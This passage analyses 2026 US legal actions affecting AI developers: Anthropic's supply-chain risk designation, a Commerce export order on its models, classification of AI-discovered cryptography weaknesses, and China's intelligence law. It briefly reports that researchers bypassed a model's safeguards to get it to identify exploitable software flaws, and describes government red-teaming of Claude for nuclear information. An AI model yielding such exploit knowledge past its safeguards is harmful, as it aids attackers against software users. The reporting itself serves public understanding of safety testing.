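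Henderson's reading seems more natural, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious code. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe different threats. The majority's best textual point is that the 2018 act refers to "any person", whereas the 2010 law refers to an adversary. Because the wording differs, the two courts did not directly contradict each other about the definition, but they did disagree about retaliation after looking at much the same events.

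### What remains in force

| Measure | What it did | Position after the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin found it retaliatory and held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | Stopped military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin found that Hegseth had no authority for it |
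| Designation under the 2010 law | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems | Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to have it set aside |
| Designation under the 2018 act | Excludes Anthropic from Defense Department purchases that the act covers | In force |

The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California, so its ruling did not overturn Lin's. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government, after losing in California, had itself stressed to the D.C. Circuit that the designations were separate.

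On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

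The surviving designation prevents defence contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on work it covers. Its effect on contractors who use Claude only as a tool is less clear. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers in the California case said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system. But those assurances concerned the designation under the 2010 law. The NSA's reported exceptions for Mythos show that the Defense Department can exclude a company while part of the department keeps using that company's best model.

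The designation made it expensive for Anthropic to keep its limits on Claude, though it did not give the Pentagon a version without them. Anthropic told the California court that, if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. It estimated the 2026 loss at several billion dollars.

Other developers now have to consider the consequences of blacklisting when they negotiate. Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable. A clause restricting the NSA to testing is also a contractual limit. The 2018 act concerns purchases, so it may not apply to a model supplied free for evaluation, but a developer that also sells to the military might still hesitate to insist on such a clause.

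### The export order of June 12

The Commerce Department used a different power on June 12, when it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to a single company that it needs an export licence for a stated item. The department regularly sends such letters to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners, including those living in the United States, so by its terms it also applied to allied governments' testers.

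Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only days earlier, while Mythos 5 was available only to vetted organisations. The government acted after Amazon reported that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed how much this mattered, saying the method did not give ordinary users the more sensitive abilities reserved for Mythos.

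The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for a worldwide order, because the regulation names particular countries and the letter also applied to citizens of all the others.

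Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice. A user's location would not have shown who was a foreigner, because a French engineer on a work visa in California counted as one and an American living in Paris did not. The company would have had to check the citizenship or residence status of every user, including employees of its business customers, so it switched both models off for everyone.

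On June 26 Commerce sent a second letter that exempted selected organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. By then, ordinary users had been without Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

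### What Anthropic did before the order ended

The clearest concession was a new safety filter. According to Nextgov, Anthropic said in a June 30 blog post that the filter blocked the reported workaround more than 99 percent of the time. The company also said it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and when it calls for new safeguards.

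Nextgov's account mentions no promise of early government access to later models. Such a promise would have mattered for appropriation, because officials would have used an export power to make testing less voluntary. It would also have been partly redundant, since Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI. There may have been private commitments, but the published steps concern safeguards and cooperation among companies.

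Refusing to cooperate with government testers would probably not have protected Anthropic from the order. A private company's report prompted it, and the Commerce Department acted before the NSA's testing process existed.

### Whether remote access is an export

US export law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, access to model weights is probably a release of technology. The order therefore had a stronger basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. It is harder to determine whether a customer who sends a prompt and receives an answer has been given the model's technology.

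Existing Commerce Department guidance suggests that giving someone remote access to a model is not an export. In a 2016 rule, the department said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Mayer Brown, the department also said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it lacks this power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the department's own opinions, because legislators sometimes propose to clarify a power that already exists.

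Under the export regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce could answer that access to a model is different because of distillation, in which users extract some of the model's abilities from its answers. But the two problems are similar, and it would be strange if the possibility of distillation counted for more than the possibility of recovering source code.

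Rozenshtein, the Minnesota law professor, has suggested that the government could also argue that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. An answer could qualify if a foreigner needed it to build a controlled item, and the company plainly releases its answers to users. This argument might support a narrower order, but Commerce's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and it did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make.

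Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely available software. This exception is hard to combine with the argument that users never receive the software, but Anthropic could have presented the two as alternatives. If giving someone access to Fable 5 releases the model, then offering access to the general public could amount to publishing it.

Under the existing text, the critics have the stronger argument about ordinary users. Congress could change that by passing the Remote Access Security Act, and Commerce could try to change its own definitions.

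### The lawsuit of June 23

A customer challenged the order in court before Anthropic did. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some controls on foreign trade.

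The government withdrew the order a week later, while the suit was still pending. No ruling on Legion's arguments is publicly known, and the withdrawal may have left the court nothing to decide, since it ended the restriction Legion was challenging. Commerce has therefore shown that it can take a model off the market for weeks on an untested legal theory.

### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day the government partly relaxed its order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with selected partners. OpenAI agreed and gave officials the partners' names. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default, but thought a short preview was the best way to reach more users.

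The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models to the public that month.

The request went further than the testing order, Executive Order 14409, which lets officials help choose the trusted partners but gives them no say in when the public gets access. In this case the partners already had the model, and OpenAI apparently waited for approval to offer it more widely.

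### Whether voluntary testing has become licensing

Critics from different political camps think the administration has created a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the testing framework voluntary "in name only", and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get approval.

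A licensing system normally requires permission before release and punishes companies that release without it. Two weeks after the government forced a competitor's model off the market, OpenAI behaved as if it needed permission. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but know they might face legal and financial retaliation.

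But no law required OpenAI to wait, and Fable 5 went on sale apparently without needing approval. The government withdrew it afterwards, which is closer to a product recall than to licensing. The well-documented cases also involve only two companies over a few weeks, before the White House had finished its testing framework. VandeHei's later claim that officials rejected several models would strengthen the critics' argument considerably if someone could document it.

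The evidence supports a limited version of the criticism. In June and July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic in practice needed the administration's consent to offer their newest models to the public. The evidence does not show that every frontier developer has needed consent since then. For the affected companies, the arrangement was in some ways worse than formal licensing, because a licensing law would normally set public requirements and allow applicants to appeal.

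Critics also fear favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delaying a company's release to help a competitor. It does not claim that either has happened. Just Security noted speculation that Commerce had singled out Anthropic over its dispute with the Pentagon. The Brennan Center reports that allies of the administration have denied this.

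### The case for an emergency power

The administration said it issued the export order for national security reasons, and Mayer Brown found publicly known facts that supported its concern. The models could reportedly find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. If a safeguard fails in a model that is already public, attackers can exploit the failure the same day, so the government may need to act before a full investigation is finished. Officials also had few suitable powers. Just Security suggested that Commerce might have to send private letters to individual companies unless the government was willing to adopt broader safety rules.

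Opponents of the order could reply that it hurt defenders more than attackers. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, said the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". Chinese open-weight models were starting to show similar abilities, and an American export order could not recall them. This is a good objection to a long ban, but it is less convincing against a pause of a few days while a developer repairs a safeguard.

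The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider giving the government a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It calls two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, early attempts to deal with some of these issues.

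The think tank's proposed law would have required officials to disclose what they had done about Fable 5. Anthropic announced the June order, but its text became public only when Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Commerce did not explain the threat. A judge would also have needed to hear the case quickly, because the episode lasted 18 days. Officials could have shown the judge the details of the jailbreak in private to keep attackers from learning how it worked.

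A statute that gave officials clear authority to restrict models could also make restrictions more common. Currently, officials who use export rules against a model risk losing in court, which gives them some reason to be cautious. With clear authority from Congress, that risk would be much smaller, and developers' protection would depend more on how strictly the law defined an emergency and how soon each restriction expired.

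## Classifying privately generated AI knowledge

Besides using export orders to restrict who may use a model, the US government can use secrecy law to restrict who may know what the model can do or what it has discovered. It has three main ways to do this, which differ in how far they apply to work a company has funded itself.

### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, reaches furthest into private work, but only on nuclear matters. It defines "restricted data" as all data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, producing plutonium or enriched uranium, or using those materials to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it and no official has seen it.

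Anyone who passes on restricted data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to life if they intended that result. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance. In 2001 the Energy Department applied the doctrine to private research when it classified parts of the Australian company Silex's laser process for enriching uranium.

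### Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers any technology, but only once someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who disobeys can lose the right to a patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be jailed for up to two years. Inventors can claim compensation for the damage an order causes.

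About 5,800 patent secrecy orders were in force in 2017 and a little over 6,000 in September 2022, according to Patent Office figures obtained by the Federation of American Scientists. Many cover inventions the government paid for, but some cover purely private ones.

The Invention Secrecy Act gives the government little power over AI developers, because they can avoid it by not applying for patents. Developers protect weights and training methods mainly as trade secrets, and a company that finds a new way to attack a cipher has little reason to patent it.

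### Ordinary classification and test results

Most government secrets fall under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had someone else produce it. The information must also belong to a listed category, such as cryptology or scientific matters related to national security, and its release must threaten identifiable damage.

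A developer's own research does not normally meet the first condition, however dangerous it is. President Carter's 1978 order explicitly ruled out classifying private research that used no classified information until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Later orders dropped that wording but kept the requirement for government ownership, production or control.

An NSA test of a private model easily meets that condition because the agency produces the results, so it can classify them even though the developer owns the model. A company might therefore learn that its model had crossed the threshold on the classified benchmark without learning which task it had passed or how.

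Giving a few of the developer's staff security clearances would only partly solve this. The cleared staff could read the results but not describe them to uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones able to fix the problem. If the company found the same flaw independently, it could generally publish it, but a cleared employee would have to show that the finding did not come from the classified briefing. A cautious company might therefore keep its cleared staff away from that research.

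The secrecy could also outlast any need for it. If officials cannot identify an earlier date for declassification, they normally set it ten years away, by which time the tested model will be obsolete. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide embarrassing facts or restrain competition. Someone with authorised access can challenge a classification on those grounds, but a developer that has not seen the results would struggle to know there was anything to challenge.

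### The Progressive case

The government tested the born-secret doctrine against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of nuclear plants. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article to show that nuclear secrecy was stifling public debate. Its editors asked the Energy Department to check a draft for accuracy. The department replied that the article contained restricted data, and the government sued in March.

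The magazine argued that nobody could own facts Morland had pieced together from open sources. The government answered that the act covered the data wherever he had got it, and that combining scattered facts could reveal something none of them revealed alone. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication on March 26 because he feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

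The injunction lasted less than six months. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same information himself. The government abandoned the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

*United States v. The Progressive* settled little because the appeals court never ruled on it. Warren's decision does not bind other judges, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can apply the born-secret rule to someone who had no access to official secrets. The case does show how hard it is to suppress information that several people can work out independently, and AI models that can combine thousands of papers in an afternoon would make it harder.

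### The cryptography disputes of 1977 to 1981

No equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act covers cryptography, which left the NSA in a difficult position when university researchers began publishing serious work on it in the 1970s. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that conference papers on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford University still spoke at a conference that October, but on legal advice he presented two students' work himself.

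In April 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Another order covered a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three other private inventors had designed in Seattle. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order after about two months, but Nicolai's order lasted until October.

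In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they required scientists to get permission before sharing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. The NSA still sought more authority. In January 1979 its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, argued in an unusual public speech that open publication of cryptography could damage national security and that the government needed some control over it.

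Funding was another possible means of control. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told the cryptographer Leonard Adleman that the NSA wanted to pay for part of his work. Adleman objected, fearing that the agency would then have a say in what he published.

In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, a universities' association, recommended voluntary review as a compromise, having rejected the compulsory system that the NSA preferred. Researchers would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, who served on the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research.

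The voluntary scheme suited a field in which most researchers worked at universities and wanted to publish. AI developers, by contrast, already keep most of their methods secret and may want government contracts, so the NSA has less need to persuade many independent scientists and can talk to a few companies instead.

### Whether a model could be restricted data

If a chatbot wrote a workable nuclear weapon design, the text would probably be restricted data. The Atomic Energy Act's definition does not require a human author, and *The Progressive* shows that the government may treat a new combination of public facts as secret. Convicting the developer would be harder, because prosecutors would have to prove that it had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign country. A developer that had already seen its model produce such a design in testing would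 be easier to convict than one that had not.

Whether the law covers model weights is a harder question. The criminal provision covers any document, "model", instrument or information "involving or incorporating" restricted data. Congress presumably had physical models in mind, but "involving or incorporating" could cover a file from which someone could reliably extract a weapon design. However, weights do not contain the design in readable form, and a model may produce it only after an expert asks the right series of questions. Any competent physicist could also reason from public facts towards secret ones, and that ability is not treated as classified.

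The government would have a strong practical reason not to argue that a model's weights are restricted data. If they were, only people with clearances could lawfully handle them, and the developer might have to stop selling the model to the public. Officials could get most of the same protection by asking the developer to block the dangerous answers. There is no public record of the Energy Department classifying a commercial model's weights on this ground, though the argument would give it a great deal of leverage over a company that refused to cooperate.

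### The nuclear tests with Anthropic

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons, have been testing for this problem since early 2024. Only the NNSA's staff can judge whether an answer reveals a real secret, and a private company's employees could not lawfully check it against classified facts. Anthropic therefore put a version of Claude in a top-secret government environment, where the agency's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of it.

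Anthropic has not published the results of those tests and does not have all of them. It wrote in its Claude 4 documentation that the NNSA shares only high-level measurements and guidance, to protect sensitive information. A developer is therefore already unable to see all of the government's findings about its own product. The restriction is easy to defend in this case, because a detailed list of Claude's correct answers would help someone build a bomb.

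The NNSA and Anthropic also avoided part of the problem by using an unclassified list of warning signs. The NNSA wrote the list to separate suspicious conversations from those about nuclear power or medicine. It controlled who could have the list, but because the list was unclassified, Anthropic's ordinary engineers could use it to build a classifier that automatically flags suspicious conversations with Claude. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, on several hundred artificial test prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of those about nuclear weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

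Those numbers measure the filter, not how much Claude knows. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute raised a related objection to the tests. If Anthropic had not trained the model on sensitive nuclear material, she argued, a reassuring result would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. Outsiders cannot resolve this because the questions and answers are secret.

### The encryption findings of 2026

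The born-secret rule could not help the government when AI threatened a different kind of secret in 2026. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been warning the NSA and CAISI in private talks since the summer about their models' progress on code-breaking mathematics, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

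In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly reported them to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they were making their models less likely to help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

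Officials and developers also coordinated the timing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the same day, the White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who called their cooperation with the government essential.

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it. The evidence for a pause comes from unnamed sources, since the companies did not mention one in their statement.

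A Reuters story in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) went further, reporting from two sources that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. One source said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering three lasting restrictions, which it had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
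- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.
- Developers would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not respond to its questions, and OpenAI referred the news agency to the joint statement.

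### What legal power the NSA would have

None of the three routes to secrecy gives the NSA an obvious power to stop this research. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover codes, and the Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if a company sought a patent. The NSA can classify its own analysis of a finding under Executive Order 13526, but the mathematicians who made the discovery worked for a private company, not the government.

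If a developer moved its cryptographers into a cleared team working under the NSA's direction, as has reportedly been proposed, officials could argue that the team was producing its results for the government, and classify them. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, and American developers employ experts from around the world.

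A clearance also brings a contractual duty of secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had skipped the prepublication review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim the book contained secrets. A researcher who signed a similar agreement with the NSA would have given up much of the freedom to publish that Davida and Hellman had defended.

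Commerce could also try an export order like the one it used against Anthropic in June. But export rules generally don't apply to information that its owner has published, so a developer could escape them by publishing first. That would be drastic, and it would be irresponsible if the information described a serious attack on encryption.

For now, the NSA seems to rely on requests, and the companies may well agree with them. On a podcast on December 6, Sam Altman said the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking research, which he called a "huge national security issue". But after the June order, a developer may find any request hard to refuse.

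### First look as a form of appropriation

A right to a first look would delay publication and also let the NSA use a discovery that a company had paid for. A new attack would be valuable to the agency's codebreakers until everyone had replaced the weak encryption.

The government has no clear procedure for weighing that use against the public's need to know. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) argues that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process probably does not apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide when the government keeps such a weakness secret. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses the companies found. If it did, earlier disclosure would have given everyone more time to replace the affected systems. No public evidence shows that it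 knew, and only people with access to classified information could answer the question.

NIST, the civilian agency responsible for the standards, issued a short statement on December 3 that named no affected algorithm. Soghoian found the NSA the most useful source of technical information. NIST's dependence on the NSA's expertise had already caused trouble with Dual_EC_DRBG.

Secrecy has also limited the outside experts. Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that his company had been briefed but could not share all the details. Network operators have therefore had to plan an expensive replacement without knowing how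 serious the problem is.

### Prior restraint and the First Amendment

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech or publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court rejected the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

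Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that under a law classifying AI research, the government would have to convince a court that the particular research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In their view, the First Amendment protects academic AI research and probably protects commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. Their caution is more persuasive because they favour restrictions on dangerous AI and see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable precedent.

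A working attack on widely used encryption might meet that test more easily than a general warning about superintelligent AI. But officials announced on December 2 that there was no immediate and widespread threat, which would hurt the government's case. They could reply that publishing the method would create such a threat. That is a good argument for withholding the details of an attack, but a much weaker one for withholding the fact that an algorithm is unsafe, which its users need to know.

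Model weights have less protection than research papers. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals court found that source code, which programmers write and read, could be protected speech, but did not extend this finding to the machine-readable version. The decision never became binding precedent. Mark and Scher reason that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A court might therefore uphold an order against releasing weights even though it would strike down an order against publishing a mathematical proof.

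An informal request can violate the First Amendment too. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies to suppress speech but may not use threats to coerce them into it. A developer challenging the pause would have to show that the NSA had threatened it, and no published report describes a threat.

### The case for narrow secrecy

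The best argument for some secrecy is that replacing encryption takes years, whereas using a published attack might take days. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Until banks, hospitals and governments have also switched, a detailed paper could help attackers more than defenders.

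Voluntary secrecy has also worked before. Mark and Scher recount how, starting in 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld sensitive nuclear papers. One of these papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it. If they had read the American result, their weapons research might have gone differently.

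The comparison is weaker for mathematics that other developers' models can also discover. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If that gap applied to cryptography, which is uncertain, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of it.

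In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Castro (2026) argues that limits on finding weaknesses in encryption could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants to preserve open research and responsible disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw to those who can fix it before publishing it. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly said that cryptographic systems become trusted by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

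These arguments are strongest against stopping research. They still allow a delay in publishing the details of a specific attack, and the companies were already delaying when they reported their findings and withheld their methods. The government could support such a delay without deciding who may study codes, for example by setting a publication date and naming the affected algorithms as soon as their users can start replacing them. A civilian body such as NIST could share the decision, so that the agency with the most to gain from keeping an attack secret would not decide alone.

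## China's National Intelligence Law and Chinese developers

China's National Intelligence Law obliges every organisation and citizen to help the country's intelligence agencies. The NSA, by contrast, has had to rely on requests to slow American code-breaking research, because no statute clearly lets it give orders. The Chinese law was central to the Western case against Huawei, and it now raises the same concern about AI developers such as DeepSeek. Legal scholars disagree about how much the law requires, but even some who read it narrowly doubt that a company could refuse a direct request.

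### The main articles

China's legislature adopted the National Intelligence Law on June 27, 2017. The current version dates from April 2018, according to China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)*. Five articles matter most to a developer:

- Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in the translation that Tanner (2017) gives in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. They must also keep secret what they learn about that work.
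- Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.
- Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation".
- Article 16 lets intelligence officers with the right papers enter restricted premises, question people, and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items".
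- Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings. They must return these afterwards, pay for using them and compensate the owner for any loss.

Tanner translates the verb in Article 14 as "demand", while the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* uses "request". The Chinese word can mean either. The distinction matters less because Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work with up to 15 days' detention, or with criminal charges in serious cases.

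None of these articles mentions software. Article 16 fits model weights best, since an officer could collect a drive that holds them. Article 17 fits badly because it lists physical property, and returning a borrowed drive does little to protect the owner if the borrower has copied it.

The full text of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) also contains some protection for companies. Article 19 forbids intelligence staff to exceed their powers or disclose trade secrets but, like the American Trade Secrets Act, does not expressly forbid using those secrets. Article 27 lets anyone report abuses and requires the authorities to investigate and tell that person what they found.

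### Duties under other Chinese laws

The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to cooperate with the police and state security agencies. Tanner thought it could burden companies more than the Intelligence Law, because it gives officials much more specific access to corporate networks, including business data and proprietary code. The legislature adopted the latest amendments in October 2025 (National People's Congress, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2025).

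The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. The agencies must first complete what the law calls strict approval procedures. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so it probably covers model weights more clearly than the Intelligence Law does. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (roughly $70,000). Alibaba could easily afford that, so it would have more reason to fear unofficial consequences.

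These duties also affect foreign companies. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that China's security laws gave Beijing more legal grounds to access and control data that American companies hold in China. Article 41 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) requires telecoms and internet providers to help state security agencies investigate espionage.

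China's 2023 rules on generative AI are closer to the model testing done in America and Britain, except that they are compulsory. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Regulators can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms and to provide technical help. The rules forbid officials to pass on trade secrets illegally, but an intelligence agency could argue that Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law makes its request legal. Chinese developers would then face a similar problem to a company whose test results pass from Britain's AI Security Institute to GCHQ.

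### The dispute over Article 7

Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security, reads the Intelligence Law broadly. He argues that earlier laws mainly required people to help catch spies, whereas this one also requires them to help with spying. The law does not define "intelligence", and it ties intelligence work to a concept of national security that covers almost any economic or technological issue. It contains no explicit right to refuse and no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

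The best-known defence of a narrow reading of the law is a 37-page opinion that Huawei commissioned from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law empowers officials to demand backdoors in Huawei's equipment, that agents cannot make companies act against their legitimate interests, and that the law does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. In Yang (2019), *Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?*, Lester Ross, a lawyer in Beijing, called the backdoor argument "disingenuous" because it avoided the question of how Huawei must cooperate. Another Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, said Huawei could not refuse.

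Huawei paid for the opinion, which is one reason to treat it with caution. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* adds that Zhong Lun's managing partner was also a deputy Party secretary, and that Clifford Chance, the London firm that reviewed the opinion, said it was not giving legal advice on Chinese law. But some academics also support the narrow reading. Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania largely backed Huawei's position, and Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University argued that the law permits only defensive intelligence work.

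Jeremy Daum, who founded the website China Law Translate, made a more detailed case in 2024. He pointed out that help under Article 7 must be "in accordance with law", so other statutes could apply, such as the one protecting personal information. The Intelligence Law penalises obstruction but sets no penalty for simply failing to help. Article 11 says agencies should collect information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China. On this reading, an agency would find it hard to use the law to justify requesting a developer's weights to build a better hacking tool.

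Commentators disagree even about what the drafting history shows. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final text has only "organisations" and citizens. Tanner took this as a concession to companies. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a 2025 paper for the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson thinks the legislature chose the general word to include every kind of organisation. Carlsson's interpretation is more natural, because a company is an organisation.

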